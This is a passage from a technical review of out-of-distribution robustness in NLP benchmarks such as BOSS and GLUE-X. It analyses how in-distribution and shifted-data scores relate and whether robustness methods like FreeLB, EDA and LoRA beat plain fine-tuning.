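Some papers cover several tasks, so the rows add up to more than 25. Several of BOSS's hard datasets were already in use in the listed papers, which include GLUE-X. ANLI appears in five of the twelve inference papers, and two of the question-answering papers tested SQuAD models on both NewsQA and SearchQA.

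### From similar domains to unrelated datasets

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, used mostly mild shifts. They tested thirteen models on seven datasets. They split some datasets by topic or genre, such as Yelp reviews by type of restaurant and Amazon reviews by type of product. They also paired similar datasets, such as SST-2 and IMDb.

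Pretrained models lost little on most of these shifts. BERT, trained on the telephone conversations in MNLI, scored 81.4% on other telephone conversations, 80.8% on face-to-face conversations and 82.3% on letters. But on one shift between two sets of captions, an LSTM (an older type of neural network) lost over 35% of its score for judging sentence similarity, while RoBERTa's score rose slightly. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that pretrained models were "moderately robust" and much more robust than their predecessors.

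Question-answering researchers were meanwhile testing models on data much less similar to the training data. *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition in which ten teams trained systems on six datasets and the organisers tested them on twelve others. The organisers kept six of the twelve secret from the teams. The test questions covered biomedical research, school textbooks, film plots, children's stories and other subjects.

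The winning system, from Baidu, had an average F1 of 84.1 on the training datasets and 72.5 on the twelve new ones. The organisers' BERT-large model fell from 76.3 to 61.8. The winner's scores varied widely between datasets, with 89.0 on questions generated from templates but only 53.5 on questions from Chinese schools' English exams.

Fisch and colleagues also trained BERT-large further on a small sample from each of six new datasets, between 674 and 2,948 questions. Its average F1 on these datasets had been 18.9 points lower than on its original training datasets, and the further training raised it by only 4.6 points. This suggests that much of the loss came from harder questions, but the samples may also have been too small to make up for the datasets being unfamiliar.

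*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) points out a further problem with such comparisons. Besides the source of the passages, the datasets differ in who wrote the questions, what the writers could see and how they marked the answers. Human F1 scores, for instance, differ by 10 points between SQuAD and NewsQA.

They therefore changed only the source of the passages. Using almost the same instructions, pay and software as SQuAD's makers, they had crowdworkers write new questions about Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. They then tested over 100 existing models on these questions. Scores on the Wikipedia set, which served as a control, differed from the original SQuAD scores by only 1.5 points on average, so the new questions were about as hard as the old ones.

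| New test set | Models' average loss in F1 | BERT-large's loss | People's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 3.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 11.5 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 11.9 | 3.0 |

The people tested were the researchers themselves, who first practised on 500 SQuAD questions. Their scores fell only slightly on the new texts, which suggests that those texts were only slightly harder to answer questions about. Miller and colleagues also checked whether the new test sets had more of the types of answer, sentence structure or reasoning that models find hard, but these differences explained little of the drop in the models' scores.

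*WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets with real-world shifts, takes another approach and looks for the groups on which a model does worst. Two of its datasets contain ordinary text:

- In its version of Civil Comments, a model classified 92.2% of all comments correctly. The researchers also calculated its accuracy separately on the toxic and the harmless comments that mention each of eight identities, such as "Christian" or "Black". The lowest of these figures was 56.0%.
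- In its version of Amazon reviews, a model predicted star ratings for reviewers who were not in the training data. It got 71.9% right overall, but 53.8% for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, meaning that it did worse than this for a tenth of reviewers.

These gaps of 36.2 and 18.1 points are each between an average and a low score from the same source, so they do not measure the loss from a change of source. The gap on Amazon was similar for reviewers the model had already seen. Part of the gap on Civil Comments may also arise because toxic comments are rare, which inflates the overall accuracy.

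### Were the earlier pairs too easy?

Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier pairs of training and test sets were often too similar and too easy, so researchers may have overestimated robustness. Their main example is SST and IMDb, which both contain film reviews and have a similarity score of 84.62, one of the highest among the sentiment datasets.

Their own results show how much the choice matters. The same T5 model, trained on Amazon reviews, gives very different impressions on an earlier selection and on BOSS's:

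Earlier selection (IMDb, Yelp, SST): (92.69 + 89.25 + 75.16) / 3 = 85.7, a loss of 5.2 points

BOSS (DynaSent, SemEval, SST): (47.38 + 49.90 + 75.16) / 3 = 57.5, a loss of 33.5 points

Both selections include SST, so the whole difference comes from replacing IMDb and Yelp with DynaSent and SemEval. The model averages 90.97 on IMDb and Yelp, slightly above its 90.94 on Amazon, so a test using only IMDb and Yelp would have shown no loss.

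The argument is weaker for the other tasks. The next table makes the same comparison for models trained on MNLI and SQuAD.

| Training set | Earlier test sets | Loss on these sets | Average loss on BOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | SNLI | 2.1 | 43.9 |
| MNLI | ANLI | 53.2 | 43.9 |
| SQuAD | SQuAD Shifts | 4.1 | 42.3 |
| SQuAD | NewsQA, SearchQA, TriviaQA, HotpotQA, Natural Questions | 30.5 | 42.3 |

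MNLI models looked much more robust in studies that tested them on SNLI than they do on BOSS. They looked less robust in studies that used only ANLI, the hardest of BOSS's three inference sets. The five question-answering sets in the last row, which one earlier paper used together, produce a performance drop nearly three-quarters as large as BOSS's.

How easy a test set is also depends on the model. BOSS's version of SQuAD Shifts has 29,753 questions, the same number as the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon sets combined. BERT-large lost an average of 8.5 points on these questions, compared with 4.1 for T5. So the set was a serious test for models of 2018 and 2019, but had become a mild one by the time Yuan and colleagues rejected it as too easy.

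### Do the two criticisms conflict?

Calderon and colleagues make the opposite criticism. They argue that hard test data and the source drop (how far a model's score falls below its score on familiar data) make models look less robust than they are.

The two criticisms disagree about which shifts should count, and only the second one questions the score from which researchers measure a loss. Results for RoBERTa-large on inference show how much each choice matters. When Calderon and colleagues trained it on one MNLI genre and tested it on another, it lost 1.5 points on average. From MNLI to WANLI, the estimates given earlier were a source drop of 25.7 points and a target drop (the loss compared with a model trained on WANLI) of 10.8. The gap between the mild result and the severe one splits into two parts:

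25.7 − 1.5 = (25.7 − 10.8) + (10.8 − 1.5) = 14.9 + 9.3

About 62% of the gap comes from the choice of reference score and 38% from the choice of shift. The split is the same for ANLI, which has a source drop of 57.9 and a target drop of 22.8. The comparison is rough because the models were trained on different amounts of data and the mild result is in F1 instead of accuracy. Even after the change of reference score, though, the loss on WANLI is about seven times the loss between genres, so the effect of the harder shift is not just an artefact of using the source drop.

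The source drop can also hide a loss caused by the shift when the new dataset is easier, so T5's gain of 1.75 points from Amazon to IMDb doesn't show that it generalised perfectly. Both criticisms can therefore be right about different studies.

The two studies disagree about what is typical. Calderon and colleagues base their milder verdict on shifts between similar domains, which Yuan and colleagues consider too easy to be informative. Even among these milder shifts, some drops were much larger than the average. On sentiment, RoBERTa-large lost 3.0 points on average, but its worst target drop was 19.8.

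### Sorting the earlier studies

| Study or shift | Impression it gives of robustness |
|---|---|
| SST, IMDb, Yelp and Amazon paired with one another | Too favourable |
| MNLI to SNLI | Too favourable |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Too favourable overall, but fair as a comparison of old and new models |
| MNLI to HANS or ANLI | Too unfavourable |
| Fisch and colleagues | Probably somewhat too unfavourable |
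| Miller and colleagues | Neither, for a change of source text |
| Text datasets in *WILDS* | Neither, because they measure uneven performance |

Saying that a test set overstates or understates robustness assumes that readers take its result as an estimate of robustness in general. A loss of 2 points from MNLI to SNLI correctly measures the effect of that shift. It is misleading only if used as evidence of how a model would perform on other text, such as contracts or tweets.

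Hendrycks and colleagues' comparison of old and new models is better supported than their conclusion that pretrained models are "moderately robust". All the models were tested on the same shifts, and the LSTM's large drop in performance shows that at least one shift was hard enough to tell the models apart. The conclusion is about how much performance pretrained models lose, which depends far more on the choice of datasets than the comparison does.

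HANS and ANLI overrepresent the kinds of item that models get wrong. The MRQA datasets were not chosen to make models fail, but nobody separated the effect of unfamiliar text from that of harder questions or different ways of marking answers. The small gain from further training suggests that unfamiliar text was only part of the reason models did worse on them.

Miller and colleagues' study comes closest to a fair test, since it has a control set, a human baseline and nearly the same labelling procedure throughout. But its average losses overstate those of newer models because they include many older systems. One older system, a version of BiDAF, lost 21.0 points on Amazon reviews, while BERT-large lost 11.9.

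### Evidence from real use

To decide which suite is more representative, researchers would need to know what shifts deployed models encounter and how much their performance drops. *WILDS* gives a partial answer for reviews. It also tested shifts to new product categories and later years on Amazon, and to new users and later years on Yelp. It found only modest losses on many of these and left them out because the collection was meant for shifts that cause large losses. For a company whose review classifier stays on one website, these modest losses are probably more realistic than BOSS's 33.5 points.

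*Wild-Time* (2022), a benchmark of shifts over time, reports substantial drops in performance on later data and attributes them to the shift itself. It too included only datasets that showed a drop, so its results don't show how often the passage of time seriously hurts performance.

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, from April 2026, comes closest to using an unselected sample. Seegmiller and Preum used WildChat, a collection of a million requests people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They divided the English requests by month, place and type of user (defined by when people first used the service and how often they used it). They fine-tuned three open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on requests and answers from different parts of the data.

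Each test compared a model trained on one part with a model trained on data like the test requests, so the design resembles a target drop. GPT-4o judged which model answered better. For places and types of user, Seegmiller and Preum tested every pairing instead of choosing the hardest.

The model with mismatched training lost 73% of the comparisons on average across 192 settings, and 88% when the mismatch was between types of user. Better training data from some groups can't explain the 88%, because each pair of groups was tested in both directions, so such an advantage would roughly cancel out. But users may have sent many nearly identical requests, which would favour the model trained on their own group.

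The 73% shows how consistently mismatched training hurts, not how much quality falls. A model whose answers were always slightly worse would lose 100% of comparisons. In one test over time, a model trained on data from months 0 to 3 lost 53% of comparisons on month 7 and tied 15%. Two equally good models with that many ties would each lose 42.5%.

Work on detecting AI-written text shows that performance losses depend on how far the new setting differs from the old. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026), a fine-tuned RoBERTa matched or beat specialised detectors on familiar data. Detectors did worse on new subjects and on new benchmarks, where the models that wrote the text could also change, but the drops differed in size. Training on several benchmarks together did not fully solve the problem. These tests used research datasets, so they do not measure how many shifts detectors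 meet in use.

A better study would start with a random sample of deployed systems. For each one, researchers would label a few hundred recent inputs by the system's original guidelines, then measure the source drop and, where there was enough data, the target drop. The two suites make quite different predictions for such a sample. ELECTRA-large lost 14.6 points on average on GLUE-X, while the fine-tuned models on BOSS lost 33.8 points averaged over the five tasks. If losses varied between systems with a standard deviation of 15 points, a sample of 50 would give the average to within about

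1.96 × 15 / √50 = 4.2 points

which is precise enough to tell 15 from 34. The hard part would be access, because the companies that run these systems hold the data.

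## Does a better score on familiar data bring a better score on shifted data?

Models that score higher on familiar data usually score higher on shifted data too, but the size of the gain varies and the relationship sometimes reverses. On GLUE-X, the two scores rise together on all eight tasks. BOSS has one clear exception, the shift from Civil Comments to AdvCivil, where models that do better on the familiar comments do worse on the edited ones. The main reason is probably that most comments in Civil Comments are harmless, while most in AdvCivil are toxic.

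### The usual line and effective robustness

Researchers plot many models on one chart, with the ID score on the horizontal axis and the OOD score on the vertical axis. A model with equal scores lies on the diagonal, and most models lie below it. If the points form a rising line, the ID score predicts the OOD score.

Effective robustness is a model's height above that line:

effective robustness = OOD score − OOD score predicted from the ID score

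Suppose models with 90% on reviews usually get 70% on tweets, and models with 94% usually get 75%. A model with 94% and 75% is better than most at both, but its effective robustness is zero. A model with 90% and 75% has an effective robustness of 5 points. A training method can raise the OOD score just by making the model better in general, so judging the method requires looking at effective robustness too.

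Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested more than 3,000 models, nearly all on images. They transformed each model's scores on familiar and shifted data with Φ⁻¹ to make the relationship straighter, as in the agreement method described earlier. A straight line then explained 99.7% of the variance when they compared scores on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures, with scores on a later imitation of it. It explained 98.4% when the shifted data were satellite photos from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data only moved it along the line.

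The line did not hold for some shifts. On tissue slides from a new hospital, models with 95% ID accuracy scored from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Miller, Taori and colleagues also proved that a line appears in a simple mathematical setting if the direction of the shift is independent of the models. The line can disappear if someone who knows the models picks the direction. This is a reason to expect irregular results on DynaSent, ANLI, AdversarialQA and AdvCivil, which people built around models' errors.

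Pretraining can also raise a model's score on shifted data above what the line predicts, because the pretraining data may resemble the shifted data. Researchers originally measured effective robustness against a line fitted to models trained only on ID data. Every model in GLUE-X and BOSS is pretrained, so neither suite provides that baseline.

### The two scores in GLUE-X

For text, the question-answering study by Miller, Krauth and colleagues had already found a nearly straight line between scores on SQuAD and on its new test sets. GLUE-X covers more tasks but only nineteen models. Their published scores give these correlations, where 1 would mean a perfect rising line:

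| Task | Correlation between ID and OOD scores |
|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.98 |
| RTE | 0.95 |
| STS-B | 0.95 |
| QNLI | 0.92 |
| CoLA | 0.88 |
| SST-2 | 0.85 |
| QQP | 0.71 |
| MRPC | 0.60 |

Yang and colleagues describe the two scores on MRPC as "inversely correlated", but in their appendix they call the correlation extremely weak for both MRPC and QQP. Neither description fits the published scores, although these two tasks have the weakest correlations. On QQP, all nineteen ID scores lie within 2 points of each other, so there is little variation to correlate with the scores on shifted data.

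On MRPC, the three T5 models weaken the correlation by doing unusually well on the OOD data. Without them it rises to 0.70. The line through all nineteen models predicts this OOD score for T5-small:

1.381 × 89.13 − 59.91 = 63.2

T5-small actually scored 71.63, so its effective robustness is 8.4 points, the highest of any model on this task. T5-large is 5.5 points above the line and T5-base 4.8. One possible reason is that T5's pretraining included labelled datasets, among them QQP, one of the two OOD test sets for MRPC. If so, that test set was not entirely new to T5.

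### Evidence that the scores can move in opposite directions

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Oh and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed cases where a higher ID score comes with a lower OOD score. A feature that predicts the label in the training data, such as negation in natural language inference, may mislead a model on other data. They prove for a simple linear model that adding such a feature reduces the error on ID data and increases the error on OOD data if the feature changes enough between the datasets.

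They found inverse patterns on the tissue slides and on four of five further datasets, two of which contain text. In the first of these two, a very small BERT model sorted research abstracts into 172 subjects and was tested on abstracts from another period. The versions with the best ID scores did not have the best OOD scores, either within one training run or across five training methods. Two of the methods change how often a model gives each answer, so part of this trade-off may come from a change in how common each subject was between the two periods.

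The other text dataset was Civil Comments, where the OOD score was accuracy on the worst-scoring group of comments. When Teney and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model, this score and the score on familiar data usually peaked at different points in training, but there was hardly any trade-off when they trained only the last layer. In an earlier study's results, they found that higher scores on familiar data went with lower OOD scores on three inference benchmarks, but with higher OOD scores in question answering, where the shifts were milder.

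Their main criticism of other studies is about how researchers choose which models to plot. Researchers who keep only the version of each model with the best ID score discard any version with lower ID accuracy but a better OOD score. GLUE-X selected its models this way. Its positive correlations therefore show that stronger pretrained models tend to do better on both kinds of data, but they can't show whether training one model for longer improves or worsens its performance on OOD data.

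Newer results for language models are also mixed. The 2024 study of that agreement method found linear relationships between results on familiar and shifted data for SNLI and SQuAD Shifts, both mild shifts. But Boglioni and colleagues found negative correlations between some OOD datasets, which suggests that a model's effective robustness on one dataset may be a poor guide to its effective robustness in general.

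### BOSS's three patterns

Yuan and colleagues included partly trained models, so their plots cover a much wider range of ID scores than GLUE-X. They varied four things:

- the size of the model, using small, base and large versions of T5 and DeBERTa
- the number of training examples, with five random samples for each number
- the length of training, testing the model ten times during the first pass through the data and then after every pass
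- the number of weights they trained, usually by adding small trainable modules called adapters to a fixed model

For question answering, the BOSS researchers replaced the adapters with trainable prompts because even tiny adapters gave high ID scores. They then plotted ID against OOD scores for all fifteen shift pairs and sorted fourteen of the pairs into three patterns.

| Pattern | Shift pairs | Yuan and colleagues' explanation |
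|---|---|---|
| Straight rising line | Sentiment, named entities, and toxicity except AdvCivil | What a model learns about the task carries over to new data |
| Rising line with a bend, gentle and then steep | Question answering | Models learn shortcuts first and the task itself later |
| V shape, falling and then rising | Inference | A "distractor task", such as spotting shared words, misleads models until they are good enough to ignore it |

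These patterns are less certain than they look in the plots. Yuan and colleagues removed outliers by hand to make the fitted lines clearer, and they don't report how many they removed or by what rule. Removing outliers makes any pattern look more regular, and it may also exclude the models that matter most here, those with unusually high or low effective robustness.

Sentiment analysis doesn't fit the first pattern well. Each of its plots needs two lines. The gentler line starts at an ID accuracy of about 60% and mostly fits T5-small, while the steeper one starts at about 85% and fits T5-base and T5-large. Yuan and colleagues count this as a straight line because both parts rise, but together the parts look much like the bend in question answering.

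The bend itself may come largely from the axes. BOSS plots raw scores, without the transformation in *Accuracy on the Line*, and a relationship that is straight after the transformation looks curved before it. Take the line

Φ⁻¹(OOD score) = Φ⁻¹(ID score) − 1.45

For ID scores of 20%, 50%, 80% and 93%, it gives OOD scores of about 1%, 7%, 27% and 51%. The last pair is close to T5's real scores on SQuAD and AdversarialQA. The OOD score rises by only 6 points as the ID score goes from 20% to 50%, but by 24 points as it goes from 80% to 93%, although the way the model learns has not changed. The curve also bends more sharply when the loss is larger. This fits BOSS, where the bend is sharpest for SearchQA, which has the largest loss of the three, and gentlest for NewsQA, which has the smallest. Models may still move from shortcuts to real understanding, but the bend is weak evidence that they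 do.

### How much of the V shape is guessing?

Scores in the ANLI plot range only from about 28% to 38%, and random guessing would score about 33%. With 3,200 test items, the margin of error for a guessing model is 1.6 points either way, so much of the curve is hard to tell apart from guessing. The fall to 28% is too large to be chance, and it fits the idea of a misleading shortcut, because ANLI's writers looked for items that fooled models. The rise also has some support from T5-3B, a version of T5 with 3 billion parameters. After fine-tuning, it scored only 1.2 points higher than the smaller T5 on MNLI but 9.8 points higher on ANLI, with 45.97.

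ContractNLI is a weaker case. Yuan and colleagues saw no serious class imbalance in the inference datasets, but T0 and T5-3B both scored exactly 46.29 on ContractNLI when given only an instruction, presumably because each gave a single answer to every item. After fine-tuning on five examples, T5-3B scored 11.24, probably because it settled on a rarer answer. A model's score can therefore move between 11% and 46% just because its most frequent answer changes, which is about the same range as the plot's vertical axis (10% to 45%). The V shape could reflect such changes instead of a conflict between two tasks. The clearest evidence of real improvement is on WANLI, where the fully trained T5 reached 63.32.

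### Why the AdvCivil score falls

The points for AdvCivil form two lines, and both fall as the in-distribution score rises. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models rely more on spurious cues as they get better at Civil Comments, and that the typos and added sentences in AdvCivil destroy those cues.

The share of toxic comments in each dataset offers a simpler explanation. *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers* (2024) reports that 7,671 of the 97,320 comments in the Civil Comments validation set, or 7.9%, are toxic. BOSS's test set also has 97,320 comments. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) reports that 7.99% of a collection of about two million comments are toxic. No label counts are available for AdvCivil, but the scores of T0 and LLaMA-7B discussed earlier suggest that about 80% of it is toxic.

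Now consider a program that ignores the text and calls a random share s of comments toxic. Its expected accuracy is

Civil Comments: 0.08s + 0.92(1 − s)

AdvCivil: 0.80s + 0.20(1 − s)

As s falls from 1 to 0, accuracy on Civil Comments rises from 8% to 92% and accuracy on AdvCivil falls from 80% to 20%. These scores form a straight line across almost the whole of BOSS's plot, whose axes run from about 10% to 90% and from 20% to 80%, without the use of any cues, spurious or otherwise. T0, T5-3B and LLaMA-7B lie close to this line when given only an instruction. T5-3B scored 21.03 on Civil Comments and 75.94 on AdvCivil, where the line gives 70.7. LLaMA-7B scored 67.72 and 43.70, where the line gives 37.3. With the same instruction, two stronger models, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo, scored 69.14 and 80.57 on AdvCivil, far above the line's values of about 33 and 31, so they could tell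 many toxic comments from harmless ones.

Fine-tuned models also lie well above the line, so they have learned to recognise some toxicity. But they show a similar trade-off among themselves:

| Fine-tuned model | Civil Comments | AdvCivil |
|---|---|---|
| T5, second published version of its scores | 88.63 | 50.67 |
| T5, first published version | 87.15 | 57.47 |
| T5-3B | 86.32 | 60.75 |
| T5 with FreeLB, a robustness method | 85.63 | 63.55 |

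From the top row to the bottom, accuracy falls by 3.0 points on Civil Comments and rises by 12.9 points on AdvCivil. Both changes would follow if, in both datasets, the model in the bottom row correctly labelled a share of the toxic comments 17.3 points higher and a share of the harmless ones 4.8 points lower. A model can do that by labelling more comments toxic. Groups of models with different levels of skill would each form a separate downward-sloping line, which may be why the plot has two such lines.

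Label shares could also produce the rising lines for the other two toxicity datasets. T0, which called nearly every comment toxic, scored 38.48 on Implicit Hate and 44.15 on ToxiGen, so roughly those percentages of the two datasets are toxic. A random labeller that gradually switched from "toxic" to "harmless" would rise from about 38% to 62% on Implicit Hate and from 44% to 56% on ToxiGen. T5's 63.77 on Implicit Hate is barely above the 62% or so it would get by calling everything harmless. Label shares also explain why some models in these plots do better on OOD data than on ID data, since a model that calls everything toxic gets 8% on Civil Comments but 38% on Implicit Hate.

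The spurious-cue explanation may still be partly right, since the edits could also make toxic comments harder to recognise. Researchers could test it by plotting balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on toxic comments and its accuracy on harmless ones. A random labeller gets 50% on this measure whatever the label shares. If the AdvCivil line still fell, something other than label shares would have to be causing the fall.

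## Do robustness methods beat plain fine-tuning?

Robustness methods sometimes beat plain fine-tuning on shifted data, but usually by only a point or two. No method tested on all of BOSS helps on every dataset. FreeLB, the best of the five that Yuan and colleagues compared, gained 0.9 points on average. Methods that work in quite different ways tend to raise scores on the same datasets and lower them on the same other datasets, so whether a method helps depends largely on the new data.

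### How the five methods work

EDA ("easy data augmentation") adds altered copies of the training texts. It randomly replaces words with synonyms, inserts synonyms, swaps words or deletes them, and gives each copy the original label. For example, "The battery died in a week" might become "battery died in week", which is still negative. These edits are riskier in natural language inference, where swapping two words can turn "The lawyer thanked the judge" into "The judge thanked the lawyer". The new sentence may no longer follow from the premise, but EDA keeps the old label.

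FreeLB changes the word embeddings instead of the words. If X is the embeddings of a text, y its label and δ a small change, FreeLB looks for weights θ that keep the loss low even under the worst change of length up to ε:

minimise over θ: average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(X + δ, y; θ) ]

It finds the worst change only approximately. It starts with a random δ and takes a few steps in the direction that raises the loss fastest:

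δ ← Π(δ + αg/‖g‖)

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, α is the step size, and Π shortens δ if it is longer than ε. Calculating g also gives the gradient for the model's weights. FreeLB saves these weight gradients and applies their average after the last step, so the model learns from several slightly different versions of each text.

Focal loss gives less weight to examples the model already gets right. If p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label, the ordinary loss is −ln p and the focal loss is

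FL = −(1 − p)^γ ln p

Under focal loss with γ = 2, an easy text with p = 0.9 adds 0.001 to the loss, compared with 0.105 under the ordinary loss. A harder text with p = 0.5 adds 0.173 instead of 0.693. The harder text therefore counts about 164 times as much as the easy one under focal loss, compared with about 7 times under the ordinary loss. If shortcuts solve most of the easy examples, training with focal loss should favor shortcuts less.

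Label smoothing discourages extreme confidence. It takes a small share ε of the target probability and spreads it evenly over all K classes:

loss = −Σ qₖ ln pₖ, where qₖ = 1 − ε + ε/K for the correct class and ε/K for the others

With three classes and ε = 0.1, the model aims for a probability of 0.933 on the correct label instead of 1.

The ensemble pairs the main model with a bias-only model, which sees only a known shortcut. In inference, for example, it might see the hypothesis but not the premise. A common version multiplies the two models' probabilities during training:

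p̂ₖ = bₖpₖ / Σⱼ bⱼpⱼ

Here b comes from the bias-only model and p from the main one. Suppose the bias-only model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.8 because the example contains "never", while the main model gives the three labels equal probability. If "contradiction" is correct, the loss is only 0.22, compared with 1.10 for the main model alone, so the main model learns little from the example. If "entailment" is correct, the loss is 2.30 and the main model learns more. Only the main model is used at test time. The method requires someone to name the shortcut in advance, which is much easier for inference than for sentiment.

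### Results by dataset

The table shows how many points each method gained or lost compared with plain fine-tuning. Yuan and colleagues considered EDA and the ensemble unsuitable for named entity recognition and question answering.

| OOD dataset | Plain fine-tuning | EDA | FreeLB | Focal loss | Label smoothing | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaSent | 47.38 | −0.99 | +0.56 | −1.18 | −0.07 | −5.55 |
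| SemEval | 49.90 | −1.88 | −2.02 | +0.21 | −3.55 | +5.08 |
| SST | 75.16 | +0.66 | +1.50 | +1.60 | +1.03 | −11.80 |
| AdvCivil | 57.47 | 0.00 | +6.08 | +0.25 | +0.37 | −10.45 |
| Implicit Hate | 63.77 | 0.00 | −1.55 | −1.48 | −1.11 | −2.72 |
| ToxiGen | 68.83 | 0.00 | −0.85 | −1.17 | −0.85 | −3.51 |
| ANLI | 36.19 | −1.69 | −0.06 | +0.34 | +0.31 | −1.03 |
| ContractNLI | 37.06 | +9.19 | +3.88 | +2.20 | +2.30 | −19.27 |
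| WANLI | 63.32 | −16.92 | +0.26 | 0.00 | −0.46 | −45.53 |
| CoNLL | 69.10 | – | −2.44 | −8.06 | −0.29 | – |
| E-NER | 48.01 | – | +2.83 | +2.48 | +0.03 | – |
| WNUT | 45.45 | – | +2.32 | +0.06 | +1.76 | – |
| AdversarialQA | 51.19 | – | −0.12 | −0.55 | −0.26 | – |
| NewsQA | 63.77 | – | +1.26 | +0.19 | +0.20 | – |
| SearchQA | 37.47 | – | +2.10 | −1.44 | −2.96 | – |
| Average change | | −1.29 | +0.92 | −0.44 | −0.24 | −10.53 |
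| Datasets improved | | 2 of 9 | 9 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 7 of 15 | 1 of 9 |

FreeLB's largest gain is on AdvCivil, and without that dataset its average gain falls to 0.55 points. FreeLB beats plain fine-tuning on 9 of 15 datasets, but this is weak evidence by itself, because a method no better than plain fine-tuning would win on at least 9 about 30% of the time. FreeLB's average gain is close to zero for sentiment and between 0.9 and 1.4 points for each of the other tasks. In toxicity detection, the whole gain comes from AdvCivil, where a model can score higher simply by labeling more comments toxic.

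EDA seems to have damaged training for natural language inference, perhaps because its edits left many pairs with the wrong label. Accuracy on MNLI itself fell from 89.40 to 65.57. EDA's 9-point gain on ContractNLI is almost certainly not a real improvement. Its score there was 46.25, only one correct answer out of 2,091 below the 46.29 that T0 got, apparently by giving every item the same answer.

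The ensemble scored lower than plain fine-tuning on every dataset except SemEval, a set of tweets, where it scored 5 points higher. On Amazon reviews, the source it was trained on, it classified only 50.72% correctly, 40 points below plain fine-tuning. A model that does so badly on its own training source has hardly learned the task, so the gain on SemEval is weak evidence of robustness.

### How reliable are these results?

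Yuan and colleagues give one score for each method and dataset, with no measure of how much scores vary between training runs. EDA's toxicity scores also look wrong, because they match those of plain fine-tuning to two decimal places on all four datasets, which together contain 120,563 comments. Two models trained on different data would almost never match that closely, so these scores can't count as a test of EDA.

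The ensemble has the same score, 17.79, on both ContractNLI and WANLI. WANLI has 5,000 test items, so each correct answer is worth 0.02 points and a score of 17.79 is impossible. The WANLI figure is therefore probably a copying error. Without it, the ensemble's average loss falls from 10.5 to 6.2 points, which is still by far the worst result.

It is unclear whether the models were base or large. If the baseline were large and the other models smaller, the comparison would be unfair to the robustness methods. That seems unlikely because FreeLB slightly beats the baseline on Amazon, MNLI and SQuAD. All the models were probably large, since plain fine-tuning of T5-large in *SAFT* gives scores within 0.3 points of the BOSS baseline on the same three datasets.

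*SAFT* also gives an idea of how much plain fine-tuning results vary. On the fifteen OOD datasets, its plain fine-tuning scores differ from those of Yuan and colleagues by an average of 1.6 points in either direction, while FreeLB's scores differ from the baseline by 1.9. On AdvCivil, plain fine-tuning in *SAFT* reaches 64.28, higher than FreeLB's 63.55. The two groups may have used different training settings, but the comparison shows that a gain of 1 or 2 points in a single run could easily be noise.

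Plain training is a strong baseline for images too. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced a set of image tests called DomainBed in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). When they tuned plain training as carefully as the other methods, none of those methods was clearly better overall. However, their models learned from several domains at once, while each BOSS model learns from one dataset. The survey *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025) repeats the finding on BOSS. It also cites another image study, in which data augmentation and larger models helped on some shifts but no method helped on all of them.

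BOSS's results are too limited to show that robustness methods in general don't work. Two of the methods it tested, focal loss and label smoothing, were invented for image recognition and were not designed to handle a change of text source. Yuan and colleagues also left out causal intervention methods, because researchers usually apply them where training data is scarce.

### Training the last layer first

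Linear probing freezes the pretrained model and trains only a new output layer, so the model's features, the internal numbers it calculates from a text, don't change. Linear probing followed by fine-tuning (LP-FT) trains the output layer in the same way, then trains all the weights.

A simple linear model shows why the order might matter. Let the features be Bx for an input x, and the output v·Bx, where v is the output layer. With a squared loss, the gradient for B is

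(v·Bx − y) v xᵀ

The term in brackets is the model's error. In plain fine-tuning, v starts random, so the early errors are large and B changes a lot. But B changes only in directions that occur in the training inputs. Features for other kinds of input stay the same while the output layer adapts to the changed features, so the output layer no longer matches the features of shifted data. In LP-FT, v is already good when fine-tuning begins, so the errors are small and B changes less.

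Yang and colleagues compared the three approaches on GLUE-X's MNLI task with RoBERTa-base. LP-FT did slightly better than plain fine-tuning. Probing alone did poorly on both ID and OOD data, although earlier work on images had found that it can beat fine-tuning when the shift is large. Yang and colleagues suggest that frozen features are a greater handicap in language tasks, which they consider more complex. Another possible reason is that the features RoBERTa learned by predicting missing words do not capture whether one sentence follows from another. The result covers only one model and one task, whose shifts are fairly mild.

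*SAFT* contains a second test of probing, on named entities. When only the output layer of a DeBERTa model was trained, the model averaged an F1 of 42.1 on the three OOD datasets, compared with 54.6 for plain fine-tuning. The paper reports LP-FT results only on images, where LP-FT averaged 54.08 on four shifted versions of ImageNet, compared with 56.17 for plain fine-tuning.

LP-FT may not help T5 much on BOSS. T5 classifies text by filling in a word after a phrase such as "All in all, the sentiment was", so it uses an output layer that is already pretrained. In *SAFT*, T5-large classified 85.78% of Amazon reviews correctly before any fine-tuning. The large early errors that LP-FT is meant to prevent should therefore be much less of a problem, at least for sentiment.

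### Training only a few weights

Another way to protect what a model learned in pretraining is to change fewer weights. LoRA freezes each large weight matrix W and learns a small correction:

W′ = W + BA

B and A are narrow matrices. If W has 1,024 rows and columns and the correction has rank 8, training adjusts 16,384 numbers instead of about a million.

SAFT, the method the paper is named after, calculates each weight's average loss gradient over the training data, then trains only the weights with the largest gradients. On BOSS it trained 0.025–0.05% of the weights. The next table shows how LoRA and SAFT changed the scores, and whether FreeLB, focal loss and label smoothing all changed them in the same direction in the earlier experiment.

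| OOD dataset | Plain fine-tuning in *SAFT* | LoRA | SAFT | FreeLB, focal loss and label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaSent | 46.69 | +0.51 | +2.06 | Mixed |
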